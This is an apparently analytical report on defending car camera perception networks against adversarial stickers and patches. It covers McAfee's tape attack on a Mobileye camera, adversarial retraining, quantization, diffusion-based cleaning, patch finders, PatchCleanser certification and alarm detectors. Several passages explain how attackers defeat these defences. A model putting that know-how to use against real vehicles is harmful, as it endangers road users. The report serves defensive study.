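Mobileye sells carmakers a chip called EyeQ with its own vision software. It earned about 91% of its 2025 revenue from these chips, mostly through Tier 1 suppliers, which build complete parts such as camera units. A carmaker that wants the software changed may therefore have to ask the supplier, which then has to ask Mobileye.

In 2022 Mobileye released a development kit that lets carmakers add features such as displays, driver monitoring and parking functions "on top of Mobileye's core technology" (*EyeQ Kit*). This suggests that Mobileye keeps control of the vision network itself. The trade site 42how saw the kit as a response to lost customers. Its article *EyeQ Kit released, Mobileye moving towards openness?* (2022) blames "black box delivery" for Tesla's departure and for holding back new Chinese carmakers, and adds that BMW had decided to move to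 Qualcomm.

Many carmakers still accept this arrangement. For 2025, Mobileye reported repeat orders for basic driver assistance from all ten of its largest customers, and a large American carmaker chose the newer EyeQ6 High chip with Mobileye's software. Buying is cheaper than building, and one retrained network could protect many brands at once.

The McAfee demonstration shows that when a supplier does not offer a fix, protection may come only with a new car. When McAfee published its findings, neither Tesla nor Mobileye had announced a fix for the existing cameras, which used the older EyeQ3 chip. A 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera seemed immune, though McAfee tested it only briefly.

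Keeping the weights secret did not protect Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera. McAfee's researchers designed stickers using their own sign classifier, and the stickers worked on the camera almost immediately. They then removed stickers one by one until a single strip of black tape, about two inches long, made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85.

Tesla did control the software that used the sign reading. McAfee could make the car speed up only with the first version of Tesla's cruise control, and only after the driver double-tapped a lever. A carmaker with a closed perception model can, within days, stop the cruise control from adopting a sign's limit automatically, make it ignore a reading that disagrees with the map, or switch the function off. But it cannot correct the reading or decide when the supplier will.

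### Networks the carmaker or the owner can change

A company that trains its own networks, such as Tesla or comma, can start retraining on the day an attack appears, because it has the weights, recordings and tools and doesn't have to wait for another company. It still has to convert, test and release the retrained network, so in the first few days its customers would probably receive the same kind of stopgap as the supplier's customers. Its advantage comes in the following weeks, when it can send out the retrained network.

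Because openpilot's code is open, people outside the company can change the network too. Chen and colleagues retrained its distance estimate, and because comma lets users change the model, an owner could in principle install such a network the same day. But outsiders do not have comma's full set of recordings, its simulator or its test devices, so they have to retrain on whatever images they can get. One of Chen and colleagues' retrained networks produced the 43-metre underestimate. Open weights also help attackers, because the strongest attacks on openpilot's distance estimate need the network's gradients, which anyone with the weights can compute.

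Attackers can also obtain closed weights. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, point out that a manufacturer installs the same network in every car and leaves it there until the next upgrade. An attacker can extract the network from the software or from the memory of a purchased car, and then has months to design an attack that works on all the cars.

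One proposed remedy lets each car retrain its own network. While the car's computer is idle, it makes several copies of the factory weights, adds random changes to each, and retrains them. This can be up to four times as fast as training from scratch. In tests on small images, including German traffic signs, attacks designed on the factory network fooled a retrained copy only 7% to 17% of the time. The car runs several copies on each image and takes the majority answer.

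A carmaker could hardly use this method under the rules and tests described so far. Every car would have its own weights, which no engineer had tested while driving, and the only check before use would be an offline accuracy score. A million cars could need millions of entries in the register of software versions that UN Regulation 156 requires. Running each copy of the network also takes computing time, although Song and colleagues cut the total to as little as a fifth by running the copies one after another and stopping once the answer was clear.

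### Why outside researchers design defences for any network

University researchers rarely have the weights of a production car's perception model, so they have a practical reason to look for defences that work without them. Any carmaker that buys its perception model has the same problem. In *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and colleagues (2019) argue that most earlier defences relied on the assumption that whoever uses a model also designed it. As evidence that this is often false, they cite a count of 16,167 machine-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 2,200 of which reused one of five standard networks.

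By one definition, a defence is fully model-agnostic if it leaves the protected network unchanged, works on other networks without adjustment, and needs nothing from a network except its final answer. Adversarial training fails the first condition, and therefore the other two.

Their own method puts a second network, an autoencoder, in front of the classifier to rebuild each image. They trained the autoencoder against an attacker who knew about it and optimised attacks through both networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it raised accuracy under attack by up to 85.33% for a classifier it had never been trained with. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it protected only classifiers whose internals had been available during training.

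Road photographs vary far more than those in CIFAR-10, so a carmaker with a closed camera unit cannot count on such a filter working. The filter would also take up computing time on every frame. However, McAfee's attack carried over from a researcher's classifier to a closed product, which suggests that a defence trained on a similar classifier might also carry over to some extent, but nobody has shown this for a production camera.

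### Why resisting attacks takes a larger network

Retraining a network against attacks gives it a harder task without giving it more weights. Madry and colleagues, whose 2018 work made adversarial training the standard method, explained this with a picture. If each training image is a point on a sheet of paper, with stop signs on one side and speed-limit signs on the other, ordinary training has to find a border between the points, and a straight line may be enough. Adversarial training replaces each point with a small square containing every image the attacker can make from it, and the border has to run between the squares. A straight line that misses all the points may cut through several squares, in which case the border has to bend, and each bend takes more of the network's capacity.

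In their experiments with handwritten digits, small networks that learned the ordinary task well learned nothing useful when trained against a strong attack.

The proof that Lechner and colleagues cite, by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), puts a number on the problem. Let $n$ be the number of training images, $d$ the number of values in each image and $p$ the number of weights. If a network fits noisy training data almost perfectly, its sensitivity $S$, meaning how far its answer can move for a small change in the input, is at least roughly

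$$S \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{n\,d}{p}} .$$

Quadrupling the number of weights halves this lower limit on sensitivity, but does not guarantee that the network will be less sensitive. The formula only rules out low sensitivity in small networks. It may also overstate how many weights are needed, because real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels.

Recent measurements also suggest that larger networks resist attacks better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models ranging from ResNet50, a common classifier with about 25 million weights, to DINOv2-G, which has more than a billion. Attacks succeeded nearly half the time against ResNet50 and less than 15% of the time against DINOv2-G. A line fitted through all the models shows the success rate falling by 13.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in weights. But these rates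 are averages over random noise, masks over parts of the image, and corrupted or redrawn pictures. A worst-case attack computed against each network would be a harder test, and the gain from size might be smaller.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) uses an artificial task in which a model infers a rule from examples in its input. Under attack, a model needs extra examples to keep its error at the same level. Across five model sizes, the largest sixteen times the smallest, the number of extra examples needed fell steadily as size increased. The task is very different from interpreting camera images, but the result fits Lechner and colleagues' finding that larger driving networks coped better with heavy adversarial training.

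### Twice as wide, four times the work

Suppose a perception model takes 35 of the 50 milliseconds available for each image, and engineers double its width to make it more robust. Each layer of a typical vision network turns a stack of input channels, which are grids of numbers, into a stack of output channels, and the number of multiplications is proportional to

$$\text{input channels} \times \text{output channels}.$$

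A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels needs 64 × 64 = 4,096 multiplications for each position and filter element, and one with 128 of each needs 16,384. Doubling the width therefore roughly quadruples the arithmetic, and the wider network takes about 140 milliseconds to process an image. In that time, almost three new images arrive and a car at 30 metres a second travels 4.2 metres.

The table compares this with smaller changes. The last column uses the fitted line from *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, which is only a rough guide for a driving network.

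| Network | Weights | Time per image | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1× | 35 ms | – |
| 20% wider | 1.4× | 50 ms | 2 points |
| Twice as many layers | 2× | 70 ms | 4 points |
| Twice as wide | 4× | 140 ms | 8 points |

Only the network that is 20% wider fits, and only if nothing else uses the processor. Openpilot also has to run driver monitoring, so even that network would not fit. The system could process fewer images each second, but the doubled network could process only seven, and the controller would be using older information.

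The carmaker must therefore choose between a network of the same size that drives slightly worse and a larger one that the car can't run in time. Designers of a new car can avoid this choice by using a faster chip. For a car that customers already own, the remaining option is to make each multiplication faster.

### Rounding the weights

Engineers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers and convert it to 8-bit whole numbers for the car, because car chips process these faster and each weight takes a quarter of the memory. The conversion picks a step size $s$ and replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of it:

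$$\hat w = s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the 8-bit whole numbers run from −127 to 127, the step is 1/127, and a weight of 0.3 is rounded to 0.2992. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run from −7 to 7, and the same weight is rounded to 0.2857.

Rounding errors in each layer of a network could make an attack worse by reinforcing the attacker's change as it passes through, according to *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), which concerns language models. At 8 bits, this effect seems to be small. In *AERIAL* (2026), which tests networks that decode electrical brain signals, a full-precision network was right 22.83% of the time under one attack, and its 8-bit version was right 22.57% of the time.

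Such a test can make a network look more robust than it is. Rounding makes the network's output change in steps, so an attack that follows gradients may find no direction to follow. *AERIAL* checks for this by computing the attack on the full-precision network and applying it to the 8-bit one. Accuracy was 22.78%, almost the same as in the original test, so those attacks had not simply failed for lack of a usable gradient.

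Other studies have found that 8-bit networks on small devices resist some attacks better than the original networks do. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) objects that those studies reused existing attacks without adapting them to the converted networks or their chips. Attacks adapted in this way might succeed more often, so engineers can't count on the extra robustness.

The conversion also changes individual answers. The *AERIAL* networks averaged 58.99% accuracy on a small Nvidia computer and 59.22% in a simulation of the 8-bit arithmetic, but about one answer in 39 differed between the two. Yan and colleagues found the same kind of hidden change between two networks of equal accuracy, but here it appeared without any retraining.

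Converting the doubled network from 8 bits to 4 might at best halve its running time to 70 milliseconds, which is still too long. It would also reduce accuracy further. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that DeiT-s, a small image model, seemed to keep its accuracy on standard tests after 4-bit conversion but lost 4.02 percentage points on sketches of the same objects. The drop came from unfamiliar images rather than from an attack. It suggests that a converted driving network could pass its tests on ordinary roads and then do worse in conditions that were rare in training, where adversarially trained driving networks already struggled.

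None of these networks is used to drive a car, and an adversarially trained one might respond differently to rounding. Engineers would have to repeat their attack tests on the converted network, running on the chip it will use.

### Cars with older computers

Tesla is the clearest case of a manufacturer that controls its own networks but is limited by its hardware. It installed a computer called Hardware 3 in its cars from early 2019 to early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) reports that about 3.5 million cars are affected, or 40% of all Teslas on the road.

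Hardware 4, the successor to Hardware 3, has about eight times its memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch weights and intermediate results. In April 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called memory bandwidth the "chokepoint" and said Hardware 3 could not drive without supervision, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Admits He Lied to Tesla Customers' Faces for Years*. If an engineer quadruples a network's weights, the chip may run out of bandwidth before it reaches the limit of its arithmetic capacity, leaving the processor waiting for weights.

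Tesla's driver assistance software for Hardware 3 cars stayed at version 12.6 from early 2025, while Hardware 4 cars moved to version 14. In late June 2026, Tesla began sending some Hardware 3 owners a reduced version, v14 Lite. Tesla made it by distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises Premarket*.

Schock (2026), writing on a German smart-home site in *FSD v14 Lite erreicht erstmals das alte Tesla Model S/X*, reports that older Model S and Model X cars with Intel processors had to wait until mid-October for FSD v14 Lite, and that their version lacked the new parking functions. So even cars with the same generation of driving computer can need separate releases.

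Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, may not be enough to bring a robust network to an old computer. Even if the manufacturer trains the large network against attacks, the small one has the same capacity problem as before. If it learns only from ordinary images, it may also copy the large network's driving without its resistance to attacks.

Running a network close to the computer's limits also risks overheating the computer. In *Some Owners Say Tesla's New FSD Update Is Causing Their Cars' Computers*, Stumpf writes that some owners reported their Hardware 3 computers overheating after the v14 Lite update, one reaching 102 °C. Tesla's software disengages at 90 °C and stays off until the computer cools. These reports are anecdotal, other owners had no trouble, and nobody has confirmed that the update was the cause. Still, a larger or busier network produces more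 heat, and an engineer who measures its speed on a cool test bench would miss the overheating.

Replacing the computer would remove the limit, but it is slow and expensive. Tesla's options for owners are a discount on a newer car or a retrofit with a new computer, cameras and wiring. Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers of customers who had bought the self-driving package. When an analyst asked in July 2026 whether that was still the plan, Musk named several possibilities without committing to any (Electrek, *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD*, 2026). On its October earnings call, Tesla skipped a shareholder question about the upgrades (Lambert, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026).

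All this concerns new driving functions that customers had paid for. A manufacturer would have less commercial reason to replace hardware as protection against an attack that no customer has faced, though a real attack and a demand from a regulator could change that quickly. Lightly retraining the network to counter one sticker would be a much smaller job than v14 Lite, so Tesla could presumably release it sooner.

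Each additional generation of hardware adds to the work of retraining. If the computers differ as much as Tesla's do, the manufacturer needs a network of a different size for each. It must train or distil each network, convert it, test it and do the hardware check under Regulation 156. For three generations, the 50 hours of track tests for one sticker design become 150 hours.

Evidence from the road also comes in more slowly when each generation of computer has its own network. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 20% rise in crashes takes about 340 million kilometres of driving, which a million cars cover in a week. If 600,000 of those cars had the newest computer, 300,000 the one before and 100,000 the oldest, the three groups would take 12, 23 and 70 days to cover that distance. The oldest cars would have the network with the least room for robustness, and the manufacturer would wait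 longest to find out whether retraining had made it worse.

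## Can the camera image be cleaned instead?

A carmaker that cannot retrain its perception model, or cannot fit a larger one into its cars, could clean each camera image before the network processes it. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the cleaning software needs access to the image. If the carmaker buys a sealed camera unit that sends out only finished results, such as "speed limit 50", only the supplier can add that software.

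### Simple filters

Chen and colleagues tested three filters on openpilot's distance estimate and on their stop-sign detector. One was the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of the block around it. For example, if an attacker raises one pixel to 180 in a block of nine that were all near 100, the middle value is still near 100, so the filter removes the change. Inside a sticker, however, the attacker controls all nine pixels, so the middle value is one the attacker chose.

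Another filter reduces the number of brightness levels. With 8 levels instead of 256, every value from 96 to 127 becomes the same. This removes a change from 100 to 108, but it enlarges a change from 125 to 133 into a jump of 32 because those values fall in different levels. The last filter resizes the image by a random amount and may add a border or noise, so that an attack computed for particular pixels no longer lines up with them.

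The table gives the average distance error in metres. Negative numbers mean that the network placed the vehicle too close.

| Filter | Within 20 m, Auto-PGD attack | 60–80 m, Auto-PGD attack | 60–80 m, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 | 0.14 |
| Median | 25.57 | 2.20 | −1.89 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.87 | 0.94 | −2.57 |
| Random resizing | 5.04 | −21.25 | −24.18 |

At close range, random resizing did slightly better than adversarial training on the mixture of attacks, which left an error of 5.84 metres. But most of the error that remained after random resizing seems to come from the resizing itself. At close range the error was between 4.5 and 5.1 metres whether Chen and colleagues used a strong attack or harmless noise, and at long range it was always between −21 and −25 metres. If we take the middle of each distance band, vehicles at 10, 30, 50 and 70 metres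 would appear at about 15, 30, 38 and 49 metres under Auto-PGD. A network might behave this way if it had lost much of its information about distance and predicted typical values instead. Chen and colleagues point out that a distant vehicle covers few pixels, so random changes can easily erase its features.

On a motorway, an underestimate of 21 metres could cause the same kind of unnecessary braking as the retrained network's long-range error. This could also happen on ordinary journeys, because the filter processes every image, not just attacked ones. The filter can therefore change the network's outputs even when the weights are frozen, so engineers have to test the two together.

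The median filter worked well on stop signs against noise spread over the whole image. The detector found 90% of the signs under random noise, up from 63% without the filter, and 75% under FGSM, up from 61%. None of the filters helped against stickers. The detector found 83.8% of the stickered signs without a filter and between 81.3% and 83.8% with one.

A median filter removes a patch from the camera image only if the patch fills less than half of the filter's block, and a block that large also wipes out a distant car or pedestrian of the same size in the image. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested five simple filters on the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. A median filter with large blocks weakened the paper's patch attack without stopping it, and it also made ordinary detection worse.

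An attacker who knows about a simple filter can usually get around it. If the filter leaves no useful gradient, as with rounding, attackers often run the real filter on the image but ignore it when calculating how to change each pixel. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this shortcut works well against blurring and JPEG compression because their output is close to their input. Chen and colleagues do not describe recomputing their attacks for the filters either, so an attacker who knew about the filters might do better.

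### Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures by training to predict the noise added to ordinary photographs. DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, adds noise to the camera image to drown out the attacker's change, then uses a diffusion model to remove all the noise. The result should be a natural-looking picture without the attack.

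Chen and colleagues used a related method, DiffPIR, which keeps comparing the model's picture with the camera image. In the simplest case, each step chooses the pixel value $x$ that minimises

$$(y-x)^2 + \rho\,(x-x_0)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x=\frac{y+\rho\,x_0}{1+\rho}.$$

Here $y$ is the value from the camera, $x_0$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the clean value, and $\rho$ sets how much weight that estimate gets. If an attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 180 and the model estimates 100, then $\rho = 3$ gives 120. DiffPIR then adds a little noise and repeats the step. A low $\rho$ leaves much of the attack in the image, while a high $\rho$ lets the model overwrite real details of the road.

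This cut the close-range error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 4.98 metres. At 60 to 80 metres the error was −3.77 metres, much better than with random resizing. It was also the only cleaning method here that helped against stickers, raising the share of stop signs detected from 83.8% to 90.0%. But it too did some harm when there was little to repair, as with random noise, where the long-range error went from 0.14 to −5.27 metres.

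In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) attribute such harm to the usual design, which adds the same amount of noise to every pixel and so damages the normal ones along with the attacked ones. They apply different amounts of noise to different pixels. The response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* suggest another reason for caution, because the cleaning rarely restored the network's original response and more often weakened the attack by smoothing its effects.

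The main obstacle is speed. DiffPIR takes 1 to 2 seconds to clean an image, far longer than the 50 milliseconds between camera images in a car. Newer methods are much faster than their predecessors but still too slow. *NADD* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) reports 1.08 seconds for a photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection, which is 47 times faster than the best earlier method. *DBLP* (2025) reports 0.2 seconds and calls real-time cleaning feasible, but four new images would arrive in a car in that time. If the perception model takes 35 of the 50 milliseconds, cleaning would have to finish in the remaining 15, about 13 times faster than *DBLP*.

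Cleaning camera images might be fast enough for reading signs, but it is too slow for measuring the distance to a braking car. At 90 kilometres an hour, a sign that becomes readable at 60 metres stays in view for 2.4 seconds, long enough to clean 12 images at 0.2 seconds each. That might be enough for a speed-limit display if the car had a processor to spare.

Diffusion models are harder to attack than filters because they change the image more, so attacks that ignore the cleaning step fail. But *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes attacks that break DiffPure by computing the gradient through the entire chain of cleaning steps, one segment at a time to save memory. *FlowPure* (2025) concludes that researchers have often overestimated the protection diffusion-based cleaning gives. Each cleaning run adds different random noise, and DiffHammer, the strongest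 attack the paper names, concentrates on the runs that leave a weakness. In a car that cleans 20 images a second, an attack that survives 5% of the runs gets through about once a second.

Computing such attacks takes a lot of processor time. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attempt to attack a diffusion defence by training a stand-in network to imitate it. One experiment with 100 images took about 2,000 hours of processor time. A second attack succeeded, and took two data-centre processors two days. That much computation might deter a casual attacker, but a determined one has to run it only once for a whole fleet with the same software. A manufacturer also has to run it to find out how good its defence is.

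### Finding the patch

A defence can look for the patch and repair only that area instead of altering the whole image. Patches usually contain sharper contrasts than the rest of the scene, so local gradient smoothing measures how abruptly pixel values change in each small window and smooths the windows with the strongest changes.

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this filter in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. Their attack shows patches on a screen on the back of a car to lead the car behind it off its route. The attack succeeded on 13 of 14 routes (92.9%) without the filter and on 9 (64.3%) with it. The filter added 10.7 milliseconds per frame, which may fit into the frame budget.

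The improvement is weaker than it looks. On four of the five routes where the attack failed with the filter, the car still followed the attacker's route for 98% to 99% of its length. On the fifth, the attack had also failed without the filter. So the outcome changed on four routes, and if the filter had no effect, all four changes would go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

The smoothing also seems to have been extremely mild. Sun and colleagues give a blur width of 0.2. If this is in pixels, as is usual, each neighbouring pixel contributes about four millionths as much as the pixel being smoothed, so the blur changes almost nothing. This would explain why the contrasts in the patch were still 10.3 times stronger than those around it. Stronger smoothing might have worked better, but it would also have blurred lane lines and lettering. The test did not measure ordinary driving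 with the filter on.

A larger offline comparison shows that finding patches can help a great deal. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested defences on images of people carrying 94 types of patch. They scored how well 11 detectors still found the people, from 0 to 100. The average score rose from 30.7 with no defence to 71.6 with local gradient smoothing and 76.5 with NutNet, the best method. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that differ from ordinary images. Another method, PAD, scored 76.1 but took about 30 seconds an image.

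NutNet protected the detectors best although it was only average at locating the patches, and the method that located them most accurately came third in protection. One reason may be that a defence has to disrupt the patch without hiding the object behind it. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) reports that in CARLA, a patch-finding method called SAC covered so much of the vehicle that the detector had more trouble recognising it.

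Patch finders also struggle with patches unlike those they were trained on. In the same CARLA images, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) found that trained patch finders removed noisy-looking patches perfectly but missed one that resembled a camouflage pattern. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained detectors on one patch and tested them on others, and the network that was best at recognising familiar patches was not the best with new ones. They also found that noise makes patches more harmful. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, correctly classified 29.78% of images with a patch, but only 3.40% once they added random noise. Some of that drop comes from the noise alone, but the attack's success rate also rose from 46% to 78%. Cameras produce more noise at night, so tests on clean daytime images may understate the danger.

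Zheng and colleagues found that attacks designed to counter a defence could get past most of the methods. When they filmed printed patches with a phone, the defences did worst with the camera within 30 degrees of head-on, which is how a car usually approaches a sign or follows another vehicle.

### Masking without finding the patch

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, avoid having to locate the patch. Their method blanks out one square of the image at a time and runs the classifier on each masked copy. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring squares start $s$ pixels apart, each square has to be

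$$m = p + s - 1$$

pixels wide, so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. With $p$ and $s$ both 5, the squares are 9 pixels wide, and a grid of 36 masks is enough for an image of 32 by 32 pixels. The method then works as follows.

1. Run the classifier on all 36 masked images. If every answer is the same, return it.
2. Otherwise, note the most common answer. Take each mask that gave a different answer, and add every mask in the set to it in turn as a second mask.
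3. If the answer stays the same under every second mask, return it. If it changes, discard it.
4. If no answer passes step 3, return the most common answer from step 1.

This comes with a proof. Suppose the classifier recognises a clean picture of a stop sign under every possible pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. One of the masks, M, covers the patch. The patched image with M on it is identical to the clean image with M on it, so the classifier answers "stop". If all 36 answers agree, they must therefore all be "stop".

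If some other mask leads to the answer "speed limit", the method adds M as a second mask. M covers the patch, so the answer changes to "stop" and the method discards "speed limit". No wrong answer can pass step 3. If "stop" was the most common answer in step 1, the method returns it in step 4. Otherwise, the method tests M in step 2, gets "stop" under every second mask, and returns it in step 3.

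This argument holds whatever the attacker knows, so the protection can't collapse as it did in the infrared experiment. Xiang and colleagues call an image certified if it meets the condition. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the picture, they certified 62.1% of test images, while accuracy on unattacked images was 83.9%. But the engineer has to choose the masks for a particular patch size, and the proof does not cover larger patches.

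Certification also does not show whether the sign in front of a car is safe, because it needs a clean image and the right answer, and a car on the road has neither. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that if a patch has changed the classifier's answer on an image, that image can never pass the usual check, even if its clean version does. Their method can certify some of these images, but it uses up to four masks at once, which gives 66,711 possible combinations from a set of 36 masks.

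Even two masks take a lot of computation. There are 36 single masks and 630 pairs, so one image can need up to 666 runs of the classifier. If the classifier gives the same answer for all 36 single masks, those runs are enough. A small sign classifier that takes 1 millisecond per run would need between 36 milliseconds and two thirds of a second per image. A perception model that takes 35 milliseconds per run would need between 1.3 and 23 seconds. An attacker can trigger the slower second round with any patch that makes the answers disagree.

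The method suits sign recognition better than other driving tasks because it compares labels, which either match or don't, while a distance estimate changes slightly under every mask.

### When the masks require retraining

Xiang and colleagues describe PatchCleanser as compatible with any image classifier. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tried it on German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With normally trained classifiers, it certified only 1.7% of the signs for a small network and 4.8% for ResNet-50.

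A 30 sign and an 80 sign differ only in the digits in the middle, and one mask can hide them. For the small network, a mask at the edge of the sign caused about 3% errors, while one over the centre caused 50% to 59%. Certification requires the right answer under all 666 mask combinations, so the central masks prevented certification of nearly every sign, including all 651 speed-limit signs in the test. They would also make the answers disagree on many signs that nobody had attacked, so a car would often need the slow second round.

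Saxena and colleagues then trained the same classifiers on signs with two masks, placing the masks over the middle more often than random placement would. This raised the certified share to 53.5% for the small network and 60.0% for ResNet-50. The proof still holds because the training changed the weights but not the masking procedure. The table gives the percentages for ResNet-50.

| Training | Masking in use | Right on ordinary signs | Right on patched signs | Certified |
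|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 99.2 | 76.6 | – |
| Normal | Yes | 96.1 | 74.6 | 4.8 |
| With masks | No | 97.9 | 80.7 | – |
| With masks | Yes | 93.7 | 85.7 | 60.0 |

With normal training, the defence made the classifier slightly worse under attack than no defence. With retraining, it helped under attack, but errors on ordinary signs rose from 0.8% to 6.3%. On these figures alone, the retrained defence reduces total errors only if attackers have altered more than about 38% of the signs that the car reads. Saxena and colleagues computed the patches against the classifier without masking, so a patch designed to beat the masking might push the defended classifier's accuracy below 85.7%. It could never push it below 60.0%, whereas the undefended classifier has no guaranteed minimum accuracy.

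The study is small, with 2,000 test images, one training run per network and no printed stickers. It is also unclear how the retrained classifiers recognise a speed limit when masks cover most of the digits. They may rely on details around the edge that correlate with certain signs in this dataset but might not on other roads.

According to Saxena and colleagues, the original PatchCleanser work already fine-tuned its classifiers on images with blanked-out squares. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) looked for better ways to choose those squares. PatchCleanser works on ordinary photographs even without this training, because a dog is still recognisable with its middle covered, and the training improves it further. On speed-limit signs, it barely works without the training. A carmaker that chose PatchCleanser to avoid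 retraining would therefore have to retrain anyway and run all the tests that follow.

Attempts to reduce the running time lead to the same problem. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to results partway through the network, so only the later layers have to run again for each mask. This requires a network built for the purpose, so the carmaker would have to replace its existing one.

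## Can errors be caught after the network has answered?

A carmaker can also leave the camera image and the perception model unchanged and try to keep the model's errors from causing a crash. To do this, the car needs evidence of an error, such as an alarm from a separate detector or a radar reading that contradicts the camera, and a safe way to respond.

### A detector that watches the cameras

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, built a detector that uses only camera images, so it could run beside a driving model whose internals nobody outside the supplier can see. They began by measuring how much harm the attacks do. Two published driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, drove a 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator while the camera images contained one of three disturbances:

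- blur, which sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's image stabiliser;
- coloured stripes, which electromagnetic interference can cause;
- faint noise that makes a network detect objects that aren't there.

With every image blurred, Transfuser's driving score fell from 100 to 0.1 and it had 11 collisions. Blurring one image in eleven, about twice a second, lowered the score to 36. The paper gives one result per setting, and chance clearly plays a part, because Interfuser's score rose from 74 to 100 under some of the attacks.

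The detector is a small network with 1.1 million weights. It compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, both with each other and with those from a twentieth of a second earlier. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 unattacked ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics processor. Even on a much slower chip, it would fit into the time available for each frame far more easily than cleaning the image with a diffusion model would.

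However, Sahu and colleagues tested the detector only on the three attacks they had trained it on, and only on recorded images, so its alarms never affected how a car drove. They leave real cars, attackers who know about the detector, and the car's response to an alarm for later work. A sticker on a sign would probably get past this detector, because the sticker is physically part of the scene and looks consistent across cameras and successive images.

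### False alarms at 20 images a second

A low false-alarm rate per image can still produce frequent false alarms, because a car that processes 20 images a second processes 72,000 an hour. Sahu and colleagues compared their detector with an earlier one, CyberDet, which correctly passed 97.5% of unattacked samples. If CyberDet wrongly flagged 2.5% of the car's images on the road, it would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

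Almost none of the alarms would be real. In the break-even example, a million cars each drive 15,000 kilometres a year. At an assumed average speed of 50 kilometres an hour, each car drives for 300 hours and processes 21.6 million images a year. If the fleet meets 7,500 attacks a year and each lasts five seconds, 750,000 of its 21.6 trillion images contain an attack.

Let $\pi$ be the share of images that contain an attack, $t$ the share of those that raise an alarm, and $f$ the share of clean images that do. The probability that an alarm is real is

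$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Here $\pi$ is about $3.5\times10^{-8}$ and $f$ is 0.025. Even if the detector catches every attack ($t = 1$), it raises about 720,000 false alarms for every real one.

Engineers can make the car wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts but, like the four-frame rule for detected objects, this works badly when errors come in runs. If errors on successive images were independent, five false alarms in a row would happen about once in 1,400 hours. If they came in runs of 20, for example because of low sun, a five-image rule would still let through 90 runs an hour. The rule also delays the response to a real attack by up to a quarter of a second, during which a car at 30 metres a second travels 7.5 metres.

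The *AD²* detector raised no false alarms on its 1,780 clean samples, but by the $3/n$ rule its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17%, or about 120 an hour. Showing that it raises at most one false alarm per car per year would take about 65 million clean images without an alarm, or 900 hours of driving. The 1,780 samples came from at most half an hour on one simulated route.

Whether one false alarm per car per year is acceptable depends on how the car responds. If the car brakes hard and one such stop in 10,000 causes a crash (a figure invented for this example), the fleet's million false alarms would cause 100 crashes a year. A detector that cut the probability that an attack causes a crash from 5% to 1% would then prevent more crashes than it caused only if the fleet faced more than 2,500 attacks a year.

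A milder response than hard braking, such as a warning light, makes false alarms less dangerous but stops fewer attacks. Hard braking gives attackers another option, because a pattern that could never mislead the driving model might still trigger the detector and make every car with that software brake as it passed.

### Checking the lane lines

A checker can also examine the perception model's answer. *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) describes a checker for lane lines. It fits a smooth curve to each line the lane model reports, cuts a narrow strip of pixels across the curve at every point, and stacks the strips into a straight picture of the supposed line, even where the road bends. A network with only three layers then classifies the picture as a real or a fake lane.

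Without the checker, faint noise over the whole image let an attacker make the lane model replace the real lanes with almost any others. The checker caught 96% of these fake lanes, and 90% when the attacker also designed the noise to fool the checker. It caught about 98% of fake lanes created with patches. But it also rejected 4% to 5% of real lanes and took 3 milliseconds per image. Xu and colleagues used adversarial training on the checker, which takes much less computation than retraining the lane model.

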